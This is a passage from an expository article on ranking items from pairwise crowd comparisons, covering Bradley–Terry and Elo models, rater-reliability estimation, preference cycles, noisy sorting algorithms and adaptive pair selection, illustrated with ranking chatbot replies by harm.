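Researchers solve this by penalizing extreme scores. Chen and colleagues add an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, and weight these imaginary votes by a number $\lambda$. *Sorting Algorithms for Qualitative Data to Recover Latent Dimensions with Crowdsourced Judgments* (Honaker, Berkman and colleagues, 2014) uses a penalty that grows with the squared distance of each score from the average. Statisticians can also describe such a penalty as a prior, which here means assuming, before seeing the votes, that very large differences are unlikely.

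The size of the penalty strongly affects the scores of undefeated items. With $\lambda = 1$, the 10–0 result gives A and B scores of +1.38 and -1.38, and the model predicts that A will win 94% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the scores are +2.39 and -2.39, and the prediction is 99%. The votes establish that A ranks above B, but the gap between their scores depends largely on the researcher's choice of $\lambda$.

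Weak links between groups are a milder version of this problem. If only a few votes connect two groups of replies, the order within each group may be reliable while the distance between the groups remains very uncertain. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure how well a set of comparisons connects the items, which they call connectivity. In their simulations, rankings were reliably inaccurate when connectivity was low, and sometimes inaccurate even when it was high. Accuracy also depended on the distances between the items, since a small error in the scores can reverse two items that are close together.

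### Elo as a running update

A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once. Elo, the chess system that Narimanzadeh and colleagues used in their simulations, adjusts two ratings after each vote:

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K(S_A - E_A), \qquad E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

$R_A$ and $R_B$ are the current ratings. $S_A$ is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and $E_A$ is A's chance of winning based on those ratings. The number $K$, often 32, sets the size of the adjustment. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Ratings change much more after an upset than after an expected win.

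The formula for $E_A$ is the Bradley–Terry formula in other units, with a 400-point difference corresponding to odds of 10 to 1. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) explains that Elo is in effect a running approximation to a Bradley–Terry fit. Its advantage is that it can update a ranking as votes arrive.

A disadvantage of Elo is that the ratings depend on the order of the votes. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings and $K$ is 32. If A wins seven times and then loses three times, it finishes 43 points ahead. If the three losses come first, it finishes 127 points ahead. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same ten votes would put it 147 points ahead in either case. Recent votes count for more under Elo because each update reduces the effect of earlier ones. That suits chess players, whose skill changes, but not stored replies, whose text stays the same.

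Researchers can reduce the effect of vote order by using a smaller $K$, or by running the votes through Elo in many random orders and averaging the ratings. With many votes in random order, the effect on accuracy can be small. Chen and colleagues ran their reading data through TrueSkill, a similar system that Microsoft uses for Xbox games, in 50 random orders. On average, TrueSkill ranked 67.2% of the document pairs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points.

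### Raters who flip coins

Both formulas assume that every rater is trying. Honaker and colleagues relax this by supposing that a fraction $\pi$ of raters answer at random while the rest follow Thurstone's model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1 - \pi)\,\Phi\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

If 20% of raters answer at random, even a lethal reply will get only 90% of the votes on average against a harmless one, because half of the random raters will pick the wrong reply. A model that doesn't account for random answers will place the two replies too close together on the scale. With this share of random raters, an 8–2 split implies that about 87.5% of the attentive raters chose the winning reply.

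Estimating $\pi$ is difficult because a 70% share could come from attentive raters facing a close pair, or from a crowd in which 60% choose at random and the rest all pick the same item. Control questions can distinguish these cases, so Honaker and colleagues put the same easy comparison in every task. They also propose letting $\pi$ vary with signs of low effort, such as failing that comparison or finishing very quickly. This helps when most people make too few judgements to be assessed individually.

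### Scoring each rater's reliability

When raters make more judgements, a model can estimate how reliable each of them is. Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues introduced, gives rater $k$ a number $\eta_k$, the probability that the rater's choice agrees with the true preference:

$$P(k \text{ chooses } i \text{ over } j) = \eta_k\,\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} + (1-\eta_k)\,\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}$$

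If $\eta_k$ is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If it is 0.5, the formula gives 50% for every pair, so the rater's votes have no effect on the scores. If it is 0, the model counts each vote as a vote for the other item, which is useful when someone has misunderstood the question and keeps picking the less harmful reply. The program first estimates the scores as if every rater were reliable, then estimates each rater's $\eta_k$ from those scores, and keeps alternating between the two.

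On the reading data, Crowd-BT put 69.8% of pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for the plain model. The gain may be small because most of these raters were good, and the model estimated that about half were perfect. Each rater also made only about 20 comparisons, and one who agrees with the ranking 15 times out of 20 could plausibly have a true agreement rate anywhere from 53% to 89%. Bayesian versions, such as the one in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), handle this uncertainty with a prior on each rater's quality, which keeps a few votes from moving the estimate very far.

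Chen and colleagues also simulated crowds of varying quality. In each simulation, 100 raters made 4,000 judgements about 100 items, and the researchers measured the share of item pairs that each method ordered correctly. One version of Crowd-BT used five pairs with known answers to set its initial estimate of each rater's reliability.

| Average reliability of raters | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT | Crowd-BT with five known pairs |
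|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 0.67 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.50 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 0.33 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |

In the last row, most raters usually chose the wrong item. Crowd-BT then ordered only 10.9% of pairs correctly, which is worse than the plain model and almost a complete reversal of the true order. This happened because a ranking with mostly reliable raters fits the votes as well as the reverse ranking with mostly unreliable raters, so only outside knowledge can show which is true. The good result at an average reliability of 0.50 was also partly luck, since the simulated votes favoured neither direction and the reverse ranking was just as likely.

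Reliability scores therefore can't remove a shared bias. If a few nurses know the emergency rule for feverish babies and most raters don't, the model will treat the majority's order as correct and give the nurses low reliability scores. Five known pairs helped in the simulation because each simulated rater was equally reliable on every pair. Real raters may be right about burns and wrong about fevers, so known pairs about burns wouldn't reveal their mistakes about fevers.

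### Why dissenters can look careless

The same models can assign low reliability to raters who simply have different values. Suppose 70% of raters weigh severity and likelihood as Ana does, and 30% as Carla does. All of them read carefully, but the two groups would order a quarter of the pairs differently. The fitted ranking will mostly follow Ana's group, so Carla will agree with it about 75% of the time. A rater who shares Ana's views but tosses a coin on half of the questions will also agree with it about 75% of the time, so a single reliability number can't distinguish the two. The alternating estimates can make this worse, because giving less weight to Carla's group moves the ranking closer to Ana's, which lowers the estimated reliability of Carla's group again.

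Some models give each rater a sensitivity $\gamma$ that multiplies the difference between scores. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares several such methods with Crowd-BT. A rater's influence grows with $\gamma$, and a rater with a very small $\gamma$ chooses almost at random. Each rater has only one such number, so these models still treat Carla's disagreements as noise.

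The pattern of the disagreements would reveal the difference. Carla disagrees with the ranking on the same kinds of pairs every time, and so do others in her group, whereas disagreements from coin tosses are scattered randomly across all pairs. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a model that applies this idea to labels instead of pairs and estimates a separate answer for each subpopulation of raters. In simulations, the model recovered most of the minority's true answers even though the minority supplied a quarter as much data as the majority. It was less accurate for the minority than for the majority, partly because some items had too few minority raters for it to tell real disagreement from spam.

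*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested common methods for discounting spammers and found that most spammers' answers looked statistically similar to those of good annotators. The methods reliably caught only a minority of spammers, who tended to answer in a fixed way. With most methods, removing more annotators reduced the variety of opinions without identifying spammers any more accurately.

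*Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) checked samples of minority labels in two datasets and judged most of them to be valid opinions. For instance, describing women as "delicate and deserving of tender loving care" can seem kind or sexist, depending on the reader's context. These studies used labels, so they don't show how often comparison models make the same mistake, but they suggest that anyone using such a model should look at the low-scoring raters' answers before discarding them.

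### Does the quality fit on one line?

Placing items on a single line assumes that the votes satisfy stochastic transitivity. In its weak form, if most raters choose A over B and most choose B over C, then most choose A over C. In its strong form, A's share against C must also be at least as large as both A's share against B and B's share against C. The Bradley–Terry model requires more, because differences on its scale add up. If A gets 70% against B and B gets 70% against C, then A must get 84% against C. The burn replies satisfied the strong form with 80%, and ten votes are far too few to distinguish 80% from 84%.

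Votes sometimes form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Honaker and colleagues found such cycles in data with nine judgements per pair, and noted that small samples could explain them. Suppose the whole crowd would favour A over B by 55%, B over C by 55% and A over C by 60%, which is consistent with all three sitting on a single scale. The majority votes would still form a cycle about 21% of the time with nine votes per pair, and about 4% of the time with 101.

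Other cycles don't disappear with more votes. Suppose three replies differ in three kinds of harm, and each kind matters most to a third of the raters.

| What the rater cares about | Most harmful | Middle | Least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical danger | A | B | C |
| Emotional distress | B | C | A |
| Loss of privacy | C | A | B |

Each rater ranks the three replies consistently, but the majority votes form a cycle. Raters who care about danger or privacy choose A over B, those who care about danger or distress choose B over C, and those who care about distress or privacy choose C over A. Each majority is two to one, and collecting more votes only makes the cycle more certain. If each pair gets the same number of votes, a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three replies a score of 0, which implies that they are equally harmful, although no rater believes this. The fit predicts a 50–50 split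 for every pair, but the real splits are 67–33.

An absence of cycles doesn't prove that the quality has only one dimension. If each rater judges by a weighted sum of two aspects, such as likelihood and severity, with their own positive weights and no random errors, the majorities can't form a cycle. This is because every majority agrees with the rater whose ratio of the two weights is in the middle.

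The assumption of a single line can still fail. In the previous section, 60% of raters judged fever reply A more harmful than reply B, and 40% disagreed because they weighed severity and likelihood differently. Suppose we add some slightly bad advice to A to make reply A+. Everyone who compares the two finds A+ more harmful than A, but the addition is too small to change anyone's judgement against B, so A+ still gets 60% against B. On a single line, the unanimous votes for A+ over A should put A+ far ahead of both A and B. Pukdee and colleagues similarly warn that the Bradley–Terry model may be unsuitable for AI training data where the better response in a pair is sometimes an edited version of the worse one.

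Researchers can find out which kind of cycle they have by collecting more votes on the pairs involved. They can also compare predicted shares with actual ones, as Thurstone did for crimes, but a close overall match may be only weak evidence for the model. The psychologist Revelle shows in the instructions for a Thurstone-scaling program that even random rankings produce a nearly perfect fit, because the model predicts about 50% for every pair and the actual shares are also about 50%. A better test is to simulate votes from the fitted model many times and check whether the real votes contain more cycles, or larger gaps between predicted and actual shares, than the simulated ones.

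When the replies don't fit on a single line, their scores still mean something, but less. An unpenalised Bradley–Terry fit always reproduces each reply's total number of wins, whatever the raters' reasons. If every pair gets the same number of votes, the fit ranks the replies by those totals. A high score then means that these raters usually chose the reply over the others in this set.

If some pairs get more votes than others, the meaning of the scores also depends on which pairs those are. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit moves towards the closest available approximation to the raters' choices, with closeness measured by giving more weight to frequently compared pairs. In the cycle above, if raters compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, the scores are about +0.29 for A, 0 for C and -0.29 for B. If their opinions stay the same but they compare B with C most often,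 B comes first and C last.

More data doesn't fix the Bradley–Terry model's errors when choices don't follow the model. Pukdee and colleagues simulated one set of choices that followed it and one that didn't. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted vote shares were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first set and 6.6 in the second.

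## Sorting with unreliable comparisons

A Bradley–Terry fit doesn't need votes on every pair, so researchers can save money by using a sorting algorithm to choose which pairs the crowd compares. These algorithms normally sort numbers by checking whether one is greater than another. Honaker and colleagues replaced that check with the majority answer of nine crowd raters and left the algorithms otherwise unchanged.

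### Four algorithms on one list

In this example, eight replies are numbered from 1 (least harmful) to 8 (most harmful) in the order the crowd would settle on if it judged every pair many times. The program receives the replies without their numbers, in the order 5, 2, 7, 1, 8, 4, 6, 3. An answer is correct if it agrees with the crowd's settled order, and at first every answer is correct.

Full counting compares all 28 pairs of replies and ranks the replies by number of wins. Reply 8 wins seven times, reply 7 wins six times, and reply 1 never wins.

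Bubble sort compares neighbours in the list. It starts with replies 5 and 2 and swaps them, because the more harmful reply should come later. It then compares the replies in second and third place, and so on to the end of the list. It makes further passes until one needs no swaps. Reply 8 reaches the end during the first pass. The sort takes six passes and 42 comparisons, but the crowd has to judge only 19 different pairs, because the other comparisons are repeats.

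Quicksort picks one reply at random as the "pivot" and compares all the others with it. This splits the list into a less harmful group and a more harmful group. Quicksort then splits each group the same way until no group has more than one reply.

| Group | Pivot | Less harmful than pivot | More harmful than pivot | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 7, 1, 8, 4, 6, 3 | 5 | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 7, 8, 6 | 7 |
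| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 2 | 1 | 4, 3 | 3 |
| 4, 3 | 4 | 3 | none | 1 |
| 7, 8, 6 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Finding the full order takes 13 comparisons. Replies 2 and 8 are never compared with each other, because their comparisons with reply 5 have already placed them on opposite sides of it.

Merge sort combines small sorted lists into larger ones. It first orders the replies in pairs, giving (2, 5), (1, 7), (4, 8) and (3, 6). To merge two lists, it repeatedly compares their front replies and moves the less harmful one to a new list. The first two pairs become (1, 2, 5, 7), the other two become (3, 4, 6, 8), and a last merge combines these. The whole sort takes 17 comparisons.

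Quicksort's pivots in this example happened to be better than average. On average, sorting $n$ replies takes $2(n+1)H_n - 4n$ comparisons, where $H_n = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$, or about 17 for eight replies and about 650 for 100. The next table gives the expected number of comparisons for 100 replies in random order.

| Algorithm | Different pairs | Judgements at nine per pair |
|---|---|---|
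| Full counting | 4,950 | 44,550 |
| Bubble sort | at least 2,475 | at least 22,275 |
| Quicksort | about 650 | about 5,850 |
| Merge sort | about 540 | about 4,900 |

Full counting would cost $8,910 and quicksort about $1,170 at $0.20 a judgement, the rate in the Twitter experiment described earlier. The figure for bubble sort is a minimum because half the pairs in a random list start in the wrong order, and bubble sort can correct each pair only by comparing its two replies directly.

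Merge sort needs the fewest comparisons, but it is slower to run with a crowd because each step of a merge depends on the previous answer. With quicksort, raters can judge all 99 comparisons with the first pivot at the same time. Honaker and colleagues note, however, that merge sort spreads the comparisons more evenly over the items. Quicksort's saving in comparisons also depends on choosing pivots at random. If the program always uses the first reply as the pivot and the list is already in order, it compares all 4,950 pairs.

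### Where a wrong answer ends up

Now suppose the crowd wrongly judges reply 8 less harmful than quicksort's first pivot, reply 5, and gets everything else right. The less harmful group becomes 2, 1, 8, 4, 3. Reply 8 is judged more harmful than every other reply in that group, so it ranks immediately below the pivot. The final order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 5, 6, 7.

The most harmful reply is now in fifth place. One wrong answer reversed three pairs because the program never compares reply 8 with 6 or 7. The Spearman correlation with the correct order is still 0.86, so a researcher who looked only at the correlation might not notice the error.

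*Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2015) proves a limit on this damage, measured by displacement, the total number of places by which items are out of position. Quicksort's displacement is at most twice the sum of the rank distances between the pairs that raters judged wrongly. In the example, the ranks of the misjudged pair differ by 3, so the limit is 6. The actual displacement is also 6, because reply 8 is three places out and replies 5, 6 and 7 are one place out each. If the crowd had confused replies 5 and 6 instead, the limit would have been 2.

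An early error in merge sort can leave a reply far from its correct place. If the crowd wrongly judges reply 7 less harmful than reply 1 in the first round, reply 1 goes behind reply 7. Merging compares only the reply at the front of each list, so reply 1 can't be placed until reply 7 has been. Reply 1 finishes seventh, although it is the least harmful.

Full counting limits the damage much better. A wrong answer about replies 5 and 8 moves one win from 8 to 5, so 8 ties with 7, and 5 ties with 6. Their other comparisons keep both replies close to their proper places.

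Honaker and colleagues point out that bubble sort can repair an early error, because a later pass can move a misplaced reply. Quicksort and merge sort can't, since they never return to a finished split or merge. Honaker and colleagues also suggest reusing the stored answer when bubble sort returns to the same pair, which saves money but can prevent the repair. Suppose the crowd wrongly judges reply 8 less harmful than reply 4 in the first pass. If new raters judge this pair correctly in the second pass, reply 8 moves to the end of the list and the final order is correct. If the program reuses the stored answer, the final order is 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 4, 6, with reply 4 in seventh place.

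If a fresh answer is collected each time a pair is compared, bubble sort can keep running after the list is in the correct order, because it stops only after a pass without swaps. If each answer is right 70% of the time, a correctly ordered list of eight replies has only an 8% chance of getting through a pass unchanged.

Cycles in the judgements make the ranking depend on chance, even when the stored judgements stay the same. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, quicksort ranks A first when B is the pivot, B first when C is the pivot, and C first when A is the pivot. Honaker and colleagues therefore ran each algorithm 1,000 times from different random starting orders, using the same stored judgements each time.

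### Nine raters per pair

The simplest protection against errors is to ask several people and use the majority answer. If nine independent raters are each right 70% of the time, the chance that at least five are right is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{9-k} \approx 0.90$$

This is a large improvement, but it still leaves about 65 wrong answers in 650 comparisons. Each pair would need about 101 raters for a 99% chance that all 650 majorities are right. That is about 66,000 judgements, more than full counting needs with nine raters per pair.

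Real pairs also differ in difficulty. If the whole crowd would split 52% to 48% on two replies, a majority of nine raters picks the more popular answer only 55% of the time, and reaching 90% takes about 1,000 raters. The extra raters are often a waste of money, because swapping two almost equally harmful replies does little damage to the ranking.

When most of the crowd shares a bias, extra raters only make the wrong answer more certain. In *When Majority Voting Fails*, Sun and Dance (2012) paid online workers to translate five Chinese idioms into English, with 30 workers per idiom, and the most common answer was wrong for all five. For an idiom about attempting something beyond one's ability and failing, 70% of the workers gave a literal translation about a dog failing to draw a tiger. However, the marking was strict enough to count "two birds with one stone" as wrong for an idiom about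 achieving two things at once.

When workers compared the proposed translations of the tiger idiom in pairs, the correct one won, probably because recognising a good translation is easier than writing one. But workers tended to favour the correct answer in only five of the twelve comparison experiments Sun and Dance ran, which used an idiom and three puzzles and showed two, three or four options at a time. One puzzle asked how long two chickens take to lay 32 eggs if a chicken and a half lays an egg and a half in a day and a half. Sun and Dance's estimates from 78 two-way comparisons imply that a worker would choose the most popular wrong answer over the correct one about 71% of the time. A majority vote of nine such workers would be wrong about 92% of the time.

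### Fresh answers and fixed answers

Computer scientists have worked out how many comparisons a sort needs when some answers are wrong. Their results depend mainly on whether repeating a comparison can produce a different answer.

In *Computing with Noisy Information*, Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) assume that each answer is right with probability at least $p > 1/2$ and that errors are independent, even when the same pair is compared twice. The aim is to sort $N$ items so that the probability of any mistake in the final order is at most $Q$. One solution is to run an ordinary sort and repeat each comparison enough times that the majority answer is almost certain to be right, but the number of repetitions per comparison then has to grow with $N$.

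Feige and colleagues avoid most of this repetition by letting the program backtrack. Their algorithm inserts items one at a time into an ordered list. To insert reply 6 into the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, it first compares 6 with the middle reply, 4. If the answer wrongly places 6 in the lower half, the program compares 6 with 4 again before dividing that half further. Fresh raters will probably correct the mistake, and the program then returns to the full list. When it reaches a possible final position, it keeps checking until enough answers have confirmed that position.

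This method needs a number of comparisons that grows in proportion to $N \log(N/Q)$. Feige and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this growth rate, although a better one could reduce the total by a constant factor. The result doesn't give the number of comparisons needed for 100 replies. It also requires one value of $p$ that holds for every pair, so a single 52–48 pair lowers $p$ to 0.52 and greatly increases the number of comparisons needed for the guarantee.

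Finding only the most harmful reply takes fewer comparisons than sorting all the replies, and the number grows in proportion to $N \log(1/Q)$. Feige and colleagues describe a knockout tournament in which each pair plays one game in the first round, three in the second and five in the third, so the extra games are played when fewer competitors remain. Elmenreich (2009), in *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms*, also found that a repeated knockout was the most efficient of several tournament systems when only the top places mattered. A knockout could suit a safety team that wants to find the worst replies and doesn't care about the order of the harmless ones.

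*Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) studies sorting when each pair has one fixed answer, so asking again doesn't help. Each answer is right with probability at least $\frac{1}{2} + \gamma$, and errors on different pairs are independent. The fixed answers match a study in which one person judges each pair, or a program that reuses stored majority votes.

Nobody can recover the exact order of a long list under these conditions, because the main evidence about two neighbours is a single answer that may be wrong. Braverman and Mossel instead look for the order that contradicts the fewest answers. They prove that, with high probability, its total displacement grows in proportion to $n$, so the average item's distance from its correct position does not grow with the length of the list. The worst-placed item's distance grows in proportion to $\log n$. They also show that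 it is enough to make a number of comparisons proportional to $n \log n$.

However, the computing time can grow as fast as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $1/\gamma^4$. If raters' accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, $\gamma$ halves and the exponent becomes 16 times larger. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) gives a more practical algorithm for randomly chosen pairs, assuming that every answer is equally likely to be right. Doubling the number of comparisons halves the algorithm's limit on displacement. But keeping every item within little more than $\log n$ places of its correct position still takes a number of comparisons proportional to $n^2$, as full counting does.

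Braverman and Mossel's result relies on errors being independent. If the crowd misjudges reply 8 against reply 5 but not against 6 or 7, the correct answers reveal the error. But if the crowd doesn't know the emergency rule for feverish babies, nearly all its comparisons involving the reply that omits the rule will be wrong. Those answers will agree with one another, so the best-fitting order will put that reply in the wrong place.

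### Quicksort as a way to collect votes

Maystre and Grossglauser assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so raters make most of their mistakes on close pairs. This suits quicksort, because a mistake about two neighbours displaces items only slightly. They also use a surprising earlier theorem, which shows that when quicksort never compares two items directly, it is still as likely to put them in the right order as one rater comparing them would be. About 650 votes can therefore rank 100 replies, with each of the 4,950 pairs as likely to be in the right order as if it had received its own vote.

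A single quicksort provably has a total displacement proportional to $n$ when the items are spread fairly evenly along the scale. With an average of $\lambda$ items per unit of the scale, the expected displacement is at most $2\lambda(\lambda+1)$ places per item. If neighbouring replies differ by 0.25 on average, $\lambda$ is 4 and the limit is 40 places. That limit is a strong guarantee for 10,000 replies but useless for 100, since a random order of 100 puts the average reply only about 33 places out. In simulations, displacement rose roughly in proportion to $\lambda$, not $\lambda^2$, so the actual errors were below the limit.

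Repeating the sort improves the result, because each run has new pivots and new votes. Maystre and Grossglauser prove that combining enough runs gives the correct rank to all but a vanishing share of the items. The number of runs in their theorem is impractical, because it grows in proportion to $\log^5 n$, which is already about 2,000 for 100 items.

Their simpler, practical method runs quicksort or merge sort repeatedly until the budget is spent, discards the rankings, keeps all the votes, and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them. In the eight-reply example, reply 8's loss to reply 5 would then be only one vote among many and could no longer determine reply 8's final position by itself. Sorting also produces useful votes. Quicksort compares two replies only if no earlier pivot has separated them, so the comparisons are increasingly between similar replies, whose order is hardest to settle.

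Maystre and Grossglauser tested this on a survey in which 5,000 people each ranked ten types of sushi from a set of 100. For each comparison, the program used the answer of a random person who had ranked both types. After about 1,000 comparisons, the sorting methods were as accurate as methods that choose pairs by statistical uncertainty. Sorting chose 10,000 pairs in a fraction of a second, while those methods took several hours. Accuracy was measured against a Bradley–Terry ranking from all 225,000 comparisons in the survey, so the test shows that sorting recovers a crowd's own order with little computation.

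In a second test, the researchers ranked 6,120 animated images by how well they expressed happiness. They fitted a model to real votes and simulated new votes from it, so the choices were guaranteed to follow the model. After a million comparisons, displacement was 14% larger with randomly chosen pairs than with quicksort, and 23% larger than with merge sort. Merge sort needed about half as many comparisons as random pairs to reach the same accuracy.

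Random pairs are more competitive when the goal is coarser than a full ranking. According to Maystre and Grossglauser, recovering a full ranking of $n$ items from random pairs takes a number of comparisons proportional to $n^2$. But *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* found that a number proportional to $n \log n$ was enough to keep the same accuracy when labelling items as above or below average.

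### Expert checks on close pairs

More crowd votes are a poor way to settle near-ties, but an expert can be asked instead. *Sorting from Crowdsourced Comparisons using Expert Verifications* (Vitercik, Zampetakis and Zhang, 2023) presents CandidateSort, an algorithm that does this sparingly. In its model, which is based on the just-noticeable difference from experimental psychology, every rater correctly orders two items that differ by more than a threshold $\delta$ and answers at random if they differ by less.

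Several raters judge each pair, and any disagreement marks the pair as close. The program can often order a close pair without an expert by comparing each reply with others. For example, if four replies have harm levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 and raters can't distinguish neighbours, they will disagree about replies 1 and 2. But they will unanimously judge reply 1 less harmful than reply 3 and disagree about replies 2 and 3, so reply 1 must be less harmful than reply 2. CandidateSort uses counts of unanimous results to work inwards from both ends of the ranking.

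A close pair looks clear when all its coin tosses happen to agree, which has probability $2^{1-r}$ with $r$ raters. For 100 replies with levels from 1 to 100 and a threshold of 3, there are 294 close pairs, and with five raters about 18 of them will look clear. Several replies may then seem to qualify for the same place, so an expert compares them. Under these assumptions, the algorithm always returns the correct order, and the expected number of expert checks is at most proportional to $n\delta 2^{-r}$, a limit that halves with each extra rater per pair. Vitercik and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs a number of checks proportional to the number of close pairs that look clear.

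But the crowd's part is expensive because CandidateSort needs votes on every pair. Five raters on each of 4,950 pairs would cost $4,950 at $0.20 a judgement. An expert using merge sort alone would need about 540 comparisons, so the crowd saves money only if an expert comparison costs more than about $9. Yang and colleagues' lawyers took 1.92 minutes per comparison, and at that pace the break-even rate is nearly $290 an hour.

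The noise model is also fragile. If raters are right on clear pairs 95% of the time instead of always, five of them will disagree on about 23% of those pairs, and CandidateSort will treat all of these as close. The model also assumes that experts are never wrong and that the crowd agrees with them on every clear pair. For harm, researchers still need to find out whether the crowd and the experts agree on clear pairs.

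### Hidden checks on paid workers

*Algorithmic Contract Design for Crowdsourced Ranking* (Frangias, Lin and colleagues, 2023) addresses careless workers instead of close pairs. In its model, a good worker gets every comparison right. A bad worker makes up a random order of all the items and answers according to it. Workers who make no effort are always bad, and those who make an effort are good with a known probability, such as 80%.

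The CrowdSort algorithm gives every worker some hidden pairs whose correct answers the researcher has already checked. No item appears in more than one of these pairs, so a bad worker's answers to them are independent coin tosses. If the pairs overlapped, a worker who had put A above B and B above C would have to put A above C, so the third answer would add no information.

CrowdSort discards every answer from anyone who gets a hidden pair wrong. With ten hidden pairs, a bad worker has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all of them right. Ten pairs are enough to screen 100 workers if 80% of them are good and the researcher accepts a 5% chance of failure overall. Doubling the number of workers requires only one more hidden pair.

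The remaining pairs have to reach at least one good worker each. In this example, with 100 replies, the formula gives nine workers per pair. To keep each person's reading short, the algorithm hands out small groups of replies and asks for an order within each group. It finds the groups by solving a puzzle about golfers who want to play in small groups over several days without meeting anyone twice. With nine replies, the solution is:

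| Round | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 7 | 2, 5, 8 | 3, 6, 9 |
| 3 | 1, 5, 9 | 2, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 8 |
| 4 | 1, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 9 | 3, 5, 7 |

These twelve groups contain each of the 36 pairs exactly once. For longer lists, the groups have about $\sqrt{n}$ replies each.

The researcher pays only workers who get every hidden pair right. The payment has to cover the risk that a worker tries hard but turns out to be bad at the task. If a job takes 200 comparisons and a worker values the effort of each at $0.10, the effort costs $20. With an 80% chance of success, the payment must be about $25 to make trying worthwhile. Under these assumptions, Frangias and colleagues prove that CrowdSort returns the correct order with whatever probability the researcher chose in advance, here 95%. In simulations that relaxed some of the assumptions,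 the method still recovered the correct order with slightly higher pay.

The model fits vague qualities less well, because careful people sometimes disagree about them. A worker who agrees with the researcher on 95% of hidden pairs has a 60% chance of agreeing on all ten, so 40% of such workers would lose both their pay and their influence on the ranking. Using only obvious hidden pairs would reduce this problem but, as with the known pairs in Crowd-BT, would let through workers who share a misconception about difficult pairs.

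## Choosing the next pair adaptively

Quicksort and merge sort use earlier answers to decide which pair comes next, but they treat a 9–0 vote and a 5–4 vote alike and never return to a doubtful result. Other adaptive methods estimate how uncertain each score is and choose the pair whose comparison should reduce that uncertainty most. These methods can find the few most harmful replies with many fewer votes. They can also make a ranking look far more reliable than it is, as exam researchers found when they used such a method on students' work.

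### The loop

Most of these methods follow the same steps:

1. Collect a few starting comparisons that link all the items, directly or through other items.
2. Estimate each item's score and its uncertainty.
3. Choose the pair whose answer should teach the most about whatever the researcher wants to know.
4. Ask a rater to judge that pair, add the answer to the data, and estimate the scores again.
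5. Stop according to a rule set in advance.

The third step depends on the goal. After thirty votes, the burn replies from an earlier section had scores of +0.76 for A, 0 for B and -0.76 for C. A researcher looking for the most harmful reply should now compare A with B, because C is already unlikely to be the most harmful. A researcher who wants the full order has as much reason to compare B with C as A with B.

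### Why close pairs teach the most

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one vote gives about the difference between two scores is

$$I = p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the chance that the first item wins. Statisticians call this Fisher information. It is highest when $p$ is 50%, which means that the two items have equal scores. The table shows how quickly it falls as the items move apart.

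| Difference in scores | Votes for the higher item | Information per vote | Votes needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 100 |
| 0.67 | 66% | 0.224 | 112 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.149 | 168 |
| 2.5 | 92% | 0.070 | 357 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 3,760 |

If the true difference rises from 0 to 0.1, the expected share of votes rises from 50% to 52.5%, which is detectable with enough votes. If it rises from 5 to 5.1, the share rises only from 99.33% to 99.39%. Nearly every vote goes to the same item either way, so the votes are of very little use in distinguishing a difference of 5 from one of 5.1.

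A vote on a close pair gives the most information about the size of the difference, but finding out which item is ahead can still take hundreds of votes, as with the 52–48 split in the previous section. A program that always picks the closest pair may therefore use all its votes on near-ties. It also has to calculate $p$ from the current scores, which may be badly wrong after two or three votes per item.

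### Why close pairs alone are not enough

Suppose eleven replies are spaced 0.5 apart on the scale, so the least and most harmful are 5 apart. A researcher collects 30 votes on each of the ten neighbouring pairs. Each vote carries 0.235 units of information, so the estimated difference between two neighbours has a standard error of 0.38. The distance between the two ends can only be estimated by adding up the ten differences, which gives it a standard error of 1.19.

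The researcher could instead use half of the 300 votes to compare neighbouring replies and half to compare the replies at each end of the scale with the middle reply.

| Use of 300 votes | Standard error between neighbours | Standard error between the two ends |
|---|---|---|
| 30 on each neighbouring pair | 0.38 | 1.19 |
| 15 on each neighbouring pair, 75 on each end against the middle | 0.48 | 0.58 |

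The second design halves the uncertainty about the length of the scale and makes neighbours only slightly less certain.

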